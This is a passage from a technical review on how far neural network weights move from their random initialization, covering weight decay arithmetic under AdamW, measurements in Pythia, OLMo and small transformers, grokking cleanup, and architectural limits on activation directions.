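Yang and colleagues checked these predictions on networks with three weight matrices and hidden widths from 16 to 4,096. They trained each network for 10,000 steps to tell airplanes from automobiles in 200 images. Under μP, the relative changes in the middle matrix's spectral norm and in the hidden features stayed roughly constant across widths. Under the scaling that Jacot and colleagues use, both fell as 1/√n. The close agreement surprised Yang and colleagues, because their theory covers only training runs that are short relative to the width.

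The experiment is less informative about the Frobenius norm in language models. A two-class problem with 200 images needs only a few learned directions, whereas a language model may need thousands, and each one adds to the Frobenius norm of the change. Yang and colleagues found that single updates have a low effective rank even for large batches (below 10 out of a possible 300 in one test), but many such updates in different directions can add up to a high-rank change.

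The two norms can diverge widely. For example, let W₀ be a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose entries have variance 1/4,096, so its squared Frobenius norm is about 4,096. Suppose training adds a matrix of rank 10 whose ten nonzero singular values all equal 2. This adds 10 × 2² = 40 to the squared norm, or about 1%. The cosine similarity between the trained and initial matrices, treated as long vectors, is still about 0.995.

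Although almost all of the matrix's norm comes from its initialization, the learned part dominates along the ten learned input directions. For a unit input along one of them, W₀ produces an output of length about 1 and the learned part produces one of length 2, so the learned part accounts for about 80% of the output's squared length.

How much the learned part contributes to the layer's output depends on the input. If the input is spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, the learned part supplies only about 1% of the output's squared length. It supplies more than half once over a quarter of the input's squared length lies in the ten input directions it responds to. Training favours this concentration because it builds weight updates out of the inputs. Even when the input is evenly spread, a later layer that reads only the ten output directions the learned part writes to gets about four fifths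 of its signal from the learned part.

*Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends monitoring training by studying the difference between two checkpoints. If the total change in the weights is small compared with W₀ in Frobenius norm, the initial draw dominates statistics computed from the weights' singular values, even while the network is learning. Subtracting one checkpoint from the other cancels W₀, though only approximately with weight decay, because W₀ shrinks a little between them.

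### Output scale, width and the balance between layers

The transition between the two regimes is gradual. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, mapped it by varying the output scale α and the width h. Their main network had three fully connected hidden layers and learned to sort 10,000 pictures of clothes into two groups. They subtracted the network's initial output so that training started from an output of zero. They varied α over 11 orders of magnitude and used 10 to 20 random initializations for each setting.

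The results depended mainly on the product α√h. When Geiger and colleagues plotted test error against α√h, the rescaled curves for different widths fell onto a single curve, and so did the curves for the relative change in the neural tangent kernel. When α√h was large, this change was small and fell in proportion to 1/(α√h). When α√h was about 1, the change was about as large as the initial kernel. With α fixed at 1, widening the network from 100 to 10,000 neurons raises α√h from 10 to 100, so the wider network is lazier.

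Geiger and colleagues explain the role of the product α√h by comparing two times. Hidden activations take a time proportional to α√h to change by an amount comparable to their own size. The time a lazy network takes to fit its training data does not depend on α or h, so if α√h is large, training ends before the activations have changed much.

Lazy training sometimes gave better predictions than feature learning. Fully connected networks usually had lower test error in the lazy regime, although feature learning did better when Geiger and colleagues reduced each image of a handwritten digit to ten numbers. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, did better with feature learning on the CIFAR-10 images. Chizat and colleagues likewise found that convolutional networks lost accuracy as they became lazier. Good accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence about which regime a network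 trained in.

The relative scale of the layers also matters. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, study networks in which some layers start with larger weights or have higher learning rates than others. For a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, gradient descent with very small steps conserves the quantity

δ = η_w a² − η_a‖w‖²,

where η_w and η_a are the two learning rates. A large positive δ makes the incoming weights learn faster, and a large negative δ makes the outgoing weight learn faster.

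In linear networks with enough hidden neurons, a strong imbalance in either direction leads to lazy training. In ReLU networks, the direction matters. If the outgoing weights learn faster, the network first fits the data with nearly fixed hidden features, and changes those features later only if it has too few neurons to fit the data otherwise. If the incoming weights learn faster and the overall scale is small, the features change quickly even though the parameters move very little.

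Even when a network's weights move little in total, a small group of them can be completely replaced. Suppose a neuron's outgoing weight is 10 and its incoming weight vector has length 0.1. Rotating the incoming vector by 90 degrees moves it by about 0.14, only 1.4% of the length of the neuron's full parameter vector. The neuron now responds to different inputs, and its incoming vector has no component left along its initial direction.

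In *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, Xu and Ziyin (2024) exactly solve the training of a linear network with one hidden layer, for any width and any initial weights, when all inputs lie on one line. The square of the learning speed is the sum of two terms. The first grows with the target and the learning rates, and the second depends on the inputs and the initial weights. The network is lazy when the second term dominates. Whether or not the network is lazy, gradient descent preserves a layer's response to directions perpendicular to its inputs.

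### Measured movement in trained networks

The most informative published numbers are for a small transformer trained from scratch on PathFinder, a task of deciding whether a path connects two points in an image. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) reports the norms of this model's initial and final weights and the distance between the two weight vectors. These three lengths are the sides of a triangle, so they determine the cosine similarity in the last column.

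| First-layer weights | Initial norm | Trained norm | Distance moved | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input encoder | 6.70 | 6.54 | 3.57 | 0.85 |
| Attention query | 6.57 | 49.11 | 48.66 | 0.14 |
| Attention key | 6.57 | 50.99 | 50.52 | 0.14 |
| Attention value | 6.57 | 53.05 | 52.44 | 0.15 |
| Attention output | 6.57 | 63.49 | 62.65 | 0.18 |

The attention matrices moved by seven to ten times their initial norm, which is far outside the lazy regime. The input encoder moved by only about half its initial norm, and about 73% of its final squared norm still lies along the direction of its initial weights. Leftover random weights can therefore make up most of one matrix and little of another in the same network.

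The trained query matrix still seems to contain its random initial values at full strength. Projecting the trained matrix onto the initial one gives 1.01 times the initial matrix, about what one would expect if training had left the initial matrix in place and added a much larger, unrelated one. The initial values now account for only 1.8% of the trained matrix's squared norm. However, the projection is an average, so training could also have erased the initial values along some directions and reinforced them along others.

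Pythia is the best-known public source of language model checkpoints from throughout training. *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, tracks how far the weights of Pythia models with 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters move from the initial checkpoint. In the feedforward blocks, the distance rose quickly, peaked between checkpoints 20 and 40 out of 142, and then levelled off or declined. The first block's input matrix moved much less than the others.

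Conjecture also found that the attention query, key and value weights started with a Gaussian distribution and changed to a heavier-tailed one about 20,000 steps into a run of about 140,000. The feedforward weights changed earlier. Conjecture contrasts this with neural tangent kernel theory, which predicts that weights in large models stay near their initial values. The weights of the attention output matrix remained mostly Gaussian, but training may still have replaced their initial values, because the new values can also look Gaussian.

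Weight decay can move a matrix far from its starting values even if the matrix has learned nothing. A matrix that has shrunk to zero is at a distance of 1, measured relative to its initial norm. On the same scale, two independent random draws of the same size are about √2 apart, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) confirms this figure for versions of Pythia-160M with different random seeds. Cosine similarity distinguishes shrinkage from replacement, which distance alone cannot do. The paper finds that unused padding rows in these models kept a cosine similarity above 0.999999997 between step 1 and the end of training, so weight decay changed only their length.

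The evidence from OLMo 2, whose developers also released training checkpoints, is mostly about norms. *Diffract* (2026) reports that the Frobenius and spectral norms of the model's weight matrices rose until around 100 billion training tokens and then fell, and that the singular values of the attention weights had begun to depart from the random pattern by 20 billion. The embedding table's growth gives a firmer bound. Nakatsuka and Kubo's measurements of it in the one-billion-parameter run imply that the initial random values make up only about 1.7% of the trained table's squared norm, averaged over all tokens.

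Initial weights can also leave traces in a trained network's behaviour. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compares the final hidden layer of trained transformers with the same layer at initialization, using the 50 dimensions with the strongest initial biases. The correlation was small but consistently higher than for models trained from a different seed. The influence can be large in image classifiers. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das and Beneventano (2026) trained a convolutional network with a low learning rate from initial weights of different scales. Test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points, although every version fitted more than 99.5% of the training data.

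Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so the distance is measured from the pretrained weights. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022) fine-tuned models pretrained on text or images for decision-making tasks and found small distances and high cosine similarities, with relatively larger changes in the early layers. The PathFinder transformer's weights moved further. When it was pretrained on the task's own inputs, fine-tuning moved the first layer's attention matrices by 32% to 83% of their pretrained norms. Fine-tuning is often closer to the lazy regime than pretraining is, but not always. When fine-tuning moves the weights little, most of whatever residue pretraining left also remains.

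### Which regime pretraining resembles

There is strong evidence that modern pretraining resembles the feature-learning regime. Pretrained models are useful largely because their features transfer to later tasks, and a network with fixed hidden features would have little to transfer. Conjecture also observed the change directly in Pythia's weights, where the embedding table quickly developed clear groups for digits and letters that a random table would not contain.

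There is much less evidence about how much of the initial draw survives in the hidden matrices of large language models, and the training regime alone does not determine the amount. In theory, a wide network can learn features while its hidden matrices remain mostly residue by Frobenius norm. By contrast, in the PathFinder model's attention matrices, the learned part outgrew the initial draw, which may still be present. The cosine similarity between each of Pythia's final matrices and its initial version would show which case those models are closer to. Interpreting that similarity would require knowing how much weight decay had shrunk the initial draw by the end of training.

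## How weight decay and optimizer noise erase the initial weights

Weight decay shrinks every initial random weight by the same factor, which can be calculated from the training settings alone. Gradient updates erase the initial weights much less evenly.

### Unrolling the AdamW update

AdamW, the usual optimizer for large language models, combines Adam with a weight decay step that bypasses Adam's rescaling. At step t it changes each weight w to

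wₜ = (1 − ηₜλ)wₜ₋₁ − ηₜuₜ,

where ηₜ is the learning rate at that step, λ is the strength of the weight decay and uₜ is Adam's rescaled gradient. Two steps give

w₂ = (1 − η₂λ)(1 − η₁λ)w₀ − (1 − η₂λ)η₁u₁ − η₂u₂.

Every further step multiplies all the existing terms by another factor just below one and adds a new term. After T steps, the initial value w₀ is still in the sum, multiplied by

C = (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ).

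This factor is the cumulative weight decay. Because each ηλ is tiny, C is almost exactly e⁻ˢ, where S is λ times the sum of all the learning rates. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent form with the average learning rate. For the initial weights, only the schedule's average learning rate matters, not its shape.

The formula is exact, but C can differ from the fraction of the initial weights that remains in the trained matrix, because the updates can cancel part of them. C equals this fraction for weights that never receive a gradient, such as the near-zero embedding rows of OLMoE-1B-7B, and usually overestimates it elsewhere.

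Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, rewrite the same update as a moving average:

wₜ = (1 − ηλ)wₜ₋₁ + ηλ(−uₜ/λ).

Each step mixes a small amount of −uₜ/λ into the existing weight. Old contributions, including the initial weight, fade over a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps. About 37% of the initial weight remains after one timescale, 5% after three and 0.005% after ten.

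### How much survives a typical run

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the timescale is about 33,000 steps. A run of 100,000 steps lasts three timescales and leaves 5% of each initial weight. The table gives the remaining share for other settings with the same peak learning rate and number of steps, ignoring the short warm-up at the start of most runs.

| Weight decay | Constant learning rate | Cosine schedule, falling to a tenth of the peak | Linear schedule, falling to zero |
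|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74% | 85% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 19% | 22% |
| 0.3 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

These are shares of each weight's initial value. The corresponding shares of the squared Frobenius norm are their squares, so a matrix that keeps 19% of each initial value keeps less than 4% of its initial squared norm.

The middle row is closest to common practice. Bergsma and colleagues call 0.1 the typical weight decay for language models, and list GPT-3, Chinchilla, Llama 2 and Pythia among the models trained with a cosine schedule that lowers the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also treats 0.1 as the default, but finds that the best value for performance after fine-tuning is higher. If developers start using higher values, future models will keep less of their initial random weights.

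The share also depends heavily on the length of the run. Bergsma and colleagues use a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that peaks at 0.002 and falls linearly to zero over 11,752 steps. With these settings, about 31% of the initial weights survive. In a run four times as long, about 1% survives. Small models trained on far more text than their size calls for should therefore have very little residue.

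Wang and Aitchison recommend making λ inversely proportional to dataset size, because the best timescale in their experiments was a roughly constant fraction of the dataset. Following this rule would break this link, since every run would last the same number of timescales whatever its length, and the same share of the initial weights would survive.

Such estimates can be badly wrong for two reasons. First, λ doesn't always mean the same thing. PyTorch and other major libraries multiply the decay by the learning rate, as in the formula above, but the paper that introduced AdamW used a different convention, so the same published value can imply a different rate of shrinkage. Second, developers often exempt some parameters from decay. Wang and Aitchison exempt normalization layers, which preserves nothing random because normalization gains usually start at exactly one. Exempting the embedding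 table, as in OLMo 2, matters more because C is then 1 for that table.

Short training runs can overstate how much of the initial weights survives. *Sign Lock-In* (2026) reports that the signs of randomly initialized weights persist through training, but its tests on a GPT-like model last only 2,000 and 12,000 steps. At its main learning rate of 0.0003, even a weight decay of 0.1 would shrink the initial weights only to 94% of their original size in the shorter run and 70% in the longer one. Decay multiplies each weight by a positive number, so it never flips a sign. Only gradient updates can do that, and in a short run many weights do not move far enough to cross zero.

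### Estimates for three language models

The most useful published estimates come from *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether a model that saw benchmark questions during training still has an advantage on them much later. Weight decay shrinks an update made at step t by the remaining decay factors, so the same formula gives each update's direct share of the final weights.

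Bordt and colleagues calculated these shares for three models. In a model with 124 million parameters, a visible share of the initial weights remains at the end of training. In OLMo-7B, the updates from the first 40% of training have decayed to nearly zero by the end, as have those from the first 10% in Llama 3 405B. The initial weights are older than any update and have decayed at least as much, so in the two larger models the decayed matrices should contain almost nothing of the initial draw.

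The calculation for Llama 3 405B assumes a weight decay of 0.1. The result is sensitive to this assumption because weight decay appears in the exponent. If a weight decay of 0.1 leaves 1% of the initial weights, 0.01 would leave 63%.

Bordt and colleagues also tested whether a model's behaviour follows the formula. They took the small model after it had seen some benchmark questions 144 times, and continued training it with four strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay made the model's advantage on those questions fade faster, over about 120 steps in the fastest case and tens of thousands in the slowest. In every case, the advantage faded faster than the cumulative weight decay. It also faded with no decay, so new updates must have overwritten the effect of old ones. When the later training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using fresh text, the advantage stopped falling before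 it reached zero.

This is only indirect support for treating C as an upper estimate of what remains. Benchmark accuracy depends on the whole network, and a model can lose it through small changes to a few important directions while most of its weights barely change. Nobody in the study checked the weights themselves for traces of their initial random values.

### Erasing the initial scale without weight decay

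Das and Beneventano examined how much a trained image classifier still depends on the size of its initial weights. They mainly trained ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. They drew each weight with standard deviation σ divided by the square root of the number of inputs, so σ = 1 is a standard choice, and tried 25 values of σ from 0.1 to 2.5. They combined these values with five optimizers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, for a total of 6,250 trained networks. Each network trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the data, with a peak learning rate of 0.001.

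With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, which is the 26.5-point spread mentioned earlier. The table compares it with the spread under other training recipes.

| Training recipe | Spread, batch size 16 | Spread, batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 points | 26.5 points |
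| The same for 5,000 epochs, at a constant rate | 21.9 | About 26 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a penalty of 0.01 on squared weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001, no decay | 1.6 | 4.3 |

The 5,000-epoch control shows that the networks with large initial weights did not just need more time. It used five scales and one seed, but the differences are far too large for that to matter much. Well-tuned SGD, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered images, gave the same accuracy at the smallest and largest scales with batches of 128. It also gave the best accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

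Weight decay cannot explain Adam's result, because Adam used none. AdamW and Muon had spreads of 4.7 and 4.0 points with a weight decay of 0.0001. This decay would, by the formula for C, have left about 99.5% of the initial weights after 300 epochs.

Das and Beneventano explain the differences with a network that has only two weights, a and w, and the output awx. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product aw. One step of gradient descent changes a to a − ηgw and w to w − ηga. Multiplying out the squares gives

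new (a² − w²) = (1 − η²g²) × old (a² − w²).

With infinitely small steps, the imbalance a² − w² never changes, so a trace of the initial weights lasts forever. With finite steps, the imbalance shrinks whenever g is not zero. Random batches keep g fluctuating even after the network fits the data on average, and smaller batches make it fluctuate more. The erasing effect accumulates roughly as the sum of η² divided by the batch size. In the low-rate runs with batches of 128, this sum is only 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000, so training longer hardly helped. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 16, it reaches 4.7.

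Weight decay shrinks the imbalance in proportion to η rather than η². With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, the spread was 17.4 points when the total of learning rate times decay was 0.94, and 0.9 points when it was 4.7. The formula for C gives survival of about 39% and 1% for these totals.

Adam changes the imbalance directly because it gives both weights steps of similar size regardless of their gradients. Suppose a starts at 3, w starts at 1 and the target for aw is 1. Gradient descent with tiny steps ends near a = 2.85 and w = 0.35, and the imbalance is still 8. If both weights instead move by equal amounts, as they roughly do under Adam, they end near a = 2.41 and w = 0.41, and the imbalance falls to about 5.7. Das and Beneventano use these rates to organize their results and do not claim a theorem for real image classifiers.

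The network's design probably contributes too. ResNet-9 uses batch normalization, which rescales each channel's output to a standard size and so cancels the scale of the weights before it. As a result, weights that are 25 times larger have gradients 25 times smaller. Relative to the size of the weights, each SGD step is 625 times smaller, while each Adam step is only about 25 times smaller. When networks were trained with SGD from large initial weights, the weights therefore barely changed direction and probably kept much of their specific random initialization.

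The experiment does not test that last point, because it compares accuracies averaged over random seeds at each initial scale. This shows whether accuracy depends on the scale of the initial weights, not on their individual values. A network could reach the same accuracy and weight norm at every initial scale even if its final weights still contained the initial values. The results also come from one image dataset and one family of networks, and Das and Beneventano list language models among the cases still to study.

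### What takes the place of the initial weights

Without weight decay, training updates can outweigh the initial weights, but the initial weights remain part of the sum. Adam's steps stay at a similar size even when the gradient is mostly noise from the choice of batch. If a weight's steps had random signs, T steps at learning rate η would add up to about η√T, which is 0.1 for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. In a layer with 1,152 inputs, the weights start with a typical size of 0.03 at σ = 1 and 0.07 at σ = 2.5, so noise alone could outweigh them at any scale that Das and Beneventano tried. Someone with the initial matrix could still detect it in the trained weights by projection, as in the PathFinder transformer's query matrix.

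Weight decay stops the noise from growing indefinitely. If every step were random, each weight would settle at a typical size of √(η/(2λ)), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, that is 0.039, about twice the typical initial entry in OLMo 2's embedding table. In this idealized case, training would replace the initial random weights with larger random ones, and the spectrum could look just as random as before. A random-looking matrix is therefore weak evidence that the initial weights survived.

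Real updates mix signal and noise in proportions that change during training. Bergsma and colleagues argue that early training mostly moves the weights away from their initial values, and that gradient noise then becomes the main obstacle. They favour decaying the learning rate linearly to zero, partly because the final weights then average over more updates and so contain less noise.

Under gradient descent, accumulated optimizer noise stays inside the training span, so any random weight components outside it must come from initialization. Under Adam, some of those components can also come from accumulated noise.

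Weight decay also pushes matrices towards low rank, which follows from the unrolled formula. In *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) split a trained matrix into the matrix from n steps earlier, shrunk by n decay factors, and the updates since then. In a fully connected layer, each training example adds an outer product of rank one, so the updates from n steps with batches of B examples have a combined rank of at most nB. When n is large enough, the older part is negligible and the matrix is close to one of rank at most nB, regardless of its initial weights.

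Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that this limit on rank is not necessarily small. For a language model it rules out nothing, because one batch of a million tokens already allows any rank that a matrix of width 4,096 can have. The proof covers SGD but not Adam, whose rescaling can raise the rank of an update. In their experiments on ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the number of singular values above a thousandth of the largest fell with stronger weight decay, higher learning rates and smaller batches. The effect did not occur without weight decay.

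*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* finds that stronger decay also lowers the rank of attention matrices in language models. This is likely because decay shrinks the weights in every direction at the same rate, and only directions that keep receiving consistent updates hold their size. The rest, including initial weights and abandoned components, shrink.

### Cleanup in grokking

The clearest example of weight decay removing learned structure comes from grokking, in which a network's accuracy on unseen examples rises sharply long after it has fitted its training examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed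 low until about 10,000 epochs and then rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm behind the network's final accuracy. The network maps each number to a point on a circle and adds numbers by combining rotations, using five frequencies. Knowing these frequencies let them track the algorithm during training by removing either those five or all the others and recomputing the loss. They found that the network first memorized the training pairs, then gradually built the rotation algorithm while memorization still dominated its answers. In the third and last phase, which they call cleanup, weight decay removed the memorizing components and test accuracy jumped.

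Cleanup happens because both solutions fit the training pairs, so keeping both does little to reduce the loss, while weight decay penalizes large weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a later explanation, in which the rotation algorithm replaces the other solution because it produces the same outputs with smaller weights. This explanation correctly predicted that a network could lose its general solution again if training continued on too few examples. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularization, but they cite other researchers who argue that instabilities in the optimizer can sometimes have a similar effect.

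The memorizing components were learned, and although they were unnecessary for the training data, they still had an effect, since they worsened the answers on unseen pairs until they shrank. Even less counteracts weight decay in a component that becomes inert. Under gradient descent, no gradient acts along it, so decay shrinks it at the full rate from then on.

How much of the initial weights training erases depends on the cumulative weight decay. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, ten times the usual value for language models. This gives a decay timescale of 1,000 steps, and each epoch was one step. C had fallen to about 0.005% by epoch 10,000 and to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ by the end of the run at epoch 40,000. Consistent with this, the trained matrix that maps the 512 hidden neurons to the 113 possible answers lies almost entirely in ten directions, a sine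 and a cosine for each of five frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

Even so, the embedding matrix contained a sixth frequency that later parts of the network appeared to use little. With such strong weight decay, that frequency must either still have been receiving some gradient or have stopped receiving it only recently.

Weight decay has much less time to remove inert components in language models. In the earlier example with a cosine schedule, a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, a component that becomes inert halfway through the 100,000 steps keeps about 67% of its size. One that becomes inert in the last 10,000 steps keeps about 97%, because the learning rate is by then too low for weight decay to shrink it much. Components that form during training and later become inert can therefore outlast the initial random weights.

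### Influence that outlasts the numbers

The initial weights also determine the path that training takes, so they can still affect the final weights through later updates after their direct share has decayed to zero. Bordt and colleagues make the same point about old training data.

The initial weights influence which neuron learns which feature, even if decay has reduced their initial values to a trillionth of their size. Suppose someone swaps the initial incoming and outgoing weights of two neurons in the same layer, then trains the network on the same data in the same order. Every update, and therefore the final network, will be the same as before except that the two neurons' roles are exchanged. If the first neuron would have detected dogs and the second aeroplanes, the first will now detect aeroplanes and the second dogs.

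The random initial weights can also affect whether a neuron responds to one feature or several. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, can arise by chance even when the network has plenty of neurons for every feature. Having more features to represent than neurons, a common explanation for polysemanticity, is therefore not the only cause.

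The model has n features and m hidden neurons, with m at least as large as n, and is trained to reproduce inputs that each contain a single feature. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights makes large weights grow at the expense of small ones, so each feature ends up on one neuron, usually the one that had the largest weight for it at the start. Two given features have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere and one has to move to another neuron, but if the signs are opposite, ReLU keeps the features apart and both stay. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of those that start on the same neuron have opposite signs, so about n²/(4m) neurons should end up with two features.

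Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed with this formula. With 4,096 neurons, it predicts about four shared neurons, even though there are 16 neurons for every feature. By the end of training, every weight was either zero or close to 1 or −1. The initial values were gone, but they had determined which weights became zero and which features shared a neuron.

The result depends on the assumption that two features never appear in the same input. If they often appeared together, sharing a neuron would cause errors that training could reduce by separating the features. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) says that Lecomte et al. also observed the effect in trained models, and concludes that a neuron's mixed responses alone are not enough to identify their cause.

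Similar traces may exist in language models. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models on the same data and could still tell which model had written a text, even when the models differed only in their random seed. A seed can control the order of the training data as well as the initial weights, so this result does not isolate initialization. *Transformers Are Born Biased* found evidence more specific to initialization, a weak correlation between trained transformers and their own starting points. This correlation could come from initial weights that survived training or from early changes that later training preserved, and a correlation between outputs cannot distinguish the two.

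## Activation directions that no input can produce

A network's architecture limits which activation vectors can reach a layer, regardless of the input or training data. Simple algebra gives these limits exactly.

### Exact limits from the architecture

A narrow layer limits the rank of what it writes. If the layer computes k numbers, collected in a vector z, and an n × k matrix U writes them out, every possible result is

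x = Uz,

which is a combination of the k columns of U. These vectors span at most k dimensions, however large n is. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between token positions, has this form. In a model of width 4,096 with 32 heads, each head computes 128 numbers per position, so it can write to only 128 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, give the corresponding bound for a whole attention layer, which is the number of heads times the size of each. In a standard transformer this product equals the full width, so the bound rules out nothing for the layer as a whole.

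Layer normalization removes the mean and fixes the length. For a stream vector h with D entries, mean μ and standard deviation s, it computes

z = (h − μ)/s, then x = α ∘ z + β,

where α holds the gains, β holds the offsets and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The entries of z always sum to zero. Its length is always √D, apart from the tiny effect of a constant that prevents division by zero. If a matrix reads z directly, subtracting the mean from each of its rows changes nothing, because the removed part only multiplies the sum of z's entries. RMSNorm, a variant used in the Llama models, fixes the length but does not subtract the mean.

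Mean subtraction also makes part of every matrix that writes to the stream inert. Adding the same number to all entries of the stream has no effect if every later layer subtracts the mean before reading. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) uses this fact to convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm without changing their outputs, by removing the mean from the embeddings and from everything each block writes. Because the gradient along this output direction is always zero, plain gradient descent leaves the random weights that write to it unchanged, apart from weight decay. These weights are left over from initialization and exactly inert, but they account for only one of the D output directions, or about 0.02% of a random matrix's squared norm at a width of D = 4,096.

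The activation function limits the sign of hidden activations. ReLU(s) = max(0, s) is never negative. GELU, a smooth alternative, is

GELU(s) = s·Φ(s),

where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below s. Its lowest value is about −0.17, at s ≈ −0.75. Many recent models instead use gated feedforward blocks, which multiply the activation function's output by a second linear function of the input. The product can have either sign, so this limit disappears.

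Finally, the output of an attention head at position i is a weighted average of the value vectors v₁ to vᵢ that it can see:

zᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ,

where the weights aᵢⱼ are non-negative and sum to one. The output therefore lies in the smallest convex region that contains these value vectors, and it can't be longer than the longest of them. At the first position of a text, the head sees only one value vector and has to output exactly that.

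### Outside the span or only outside the set

Some of these limits shrink the reachable span, while others shrink only the reachable set, and the consequences for the weights are very different. A weight component that sends the whole reachable span to zero is inert and can be deleted, as in the two-by-two example. Mean subtraction and narrow layers can create such components.

By contrast, a vector v can lie inside the reachable span but outside the reachable set. No input produces such a v, but a component uvᵀ still acts on some reachable vectors. To see why, write v as a combination c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ of reachable vectors. The squared length of v is then c₁(v·x₁) + … + cₘ(v·xₘ). Since this sum is positive, v·xᵢ is nonzero for at least one xᵢ, and the component maps that xᵢ to (v·xᵢ)u.

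With ReLU, the reachable set can be much smaller than its span. Suppose two neurons compute h = (ReLU(s), ReLU(−s)) from the same number s. Only one of them can be active at a time, so the reachable set consists of the two positive half-axes, and no input produces (−1, 0), (1, 1) or (1, −1). The reachable span is still the whole plane, and the next layer can use all of it. A weight row of (1, −1) outputs ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s, and a row of (1, 1) outputs |s|. With GELU, the row (1, −1) also outputs s, because GELU(s) = sΦ(s) and Φ(s) + Φ(−s) = 1.

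The same example shows why the lack of negative activations does not make any column of the next matrix inert. The first column multiplies ReLU(s), so deleting it changes the result whenever s is positive. The inputs alone could make that column inert only if the first neuron stayed at zero on every permitted input. Fixing the length of a linear layer's input vectors also makes none of its weights inert, because a sphere spans the whole space. Averaging in attention makes nothing inert either, as long as the value vectors span the head's dimensions.

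### Why exactly empty directions are rare

A bias can increase the dimension of the span from k to k + 1. If the narrow layer's output is x = Uz + c, with a fixed vector c, a component B with BU = 0 outputs the constant Bc on every input. One can delete B without changing the network's output by adding Bc to the bias of the layer that contains B. The offsets in layer normalization have the same effect. A row of weights equal to (1/α₁, …, 1/α_D) cancels the gains and outputs zero on α ∘ z, but on the full output α ∘ z + β it outputs the constant β₁/α₁ + … + β_D/α_D.

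Nonlinear functions can widen the span much further. Suppose three neurons take a single number s as input and output ReLU(s), ReLU(s − 1) and ReLU(s − 2). At s = 1, 2 and 3 they produce (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), which are linearly independent, so the outputs span three dimensions even though they depend on one number. The rank limit of a narrow layer therefore holds only until the next nonlinear function.

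Residual connections have the largest effect in transformers, because every later layer's input is a sum that includes the token embeddings. A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the stream has dimensions, and the embedding table starts out random, so the embeddings alone normally span the whole stream. The 128-dimensional limit on a head therefore restricts the virtual weights between that head and a later layer, but not the later layer's weights as a whole. A component that doesn't respond to one head's 128 directions may respond to another head's output.

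For matrices that read from the stream, the mean direction is therefore the only one that the architecture reliably keeps at zero, and only in models with LayerNorm. In a model with RMSNorm and gated feedforward blocks, none of the limits above keeps a whole direction of the stream at zero, so any exactly inert component there must come from what training did to particular weights.

### How many dimensions real activations use

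Activations can still be very small along some directions. To measure this, researchers usually run a network on sample inputs, record the activation vectors at a layer and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions ordered by the activations' variance along them. The number of dimensions the activations use then depends on a cut-off. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along 100 directions and 1 along another 900. If we count the fewest directions that together hold at least 90% of the variance, the activations use 99 dimensions. If we count every direction whose standard deviation exceeds 1% of the largest, they use all 1,000.

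*Compressing Transformers: Features Are Low-Rank, but Weights Are Not!* (Yu and Wu, 2023) applies the 90% rule to two kinds of layer in each of the 12 transformer blocks of DeiT-B, an image classifier. Yu and Wu ran the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through the model and found that the layers' outputs needed a smaller share of their dimensions to reach 90% than the weight matrices did. The matrices were nearly full rank. A full-rank matrix can have low-dimensional outputs if much of it acts on directions in which the inputs vary little. Leftover random weights would produce this pattern, but learned weights could too.

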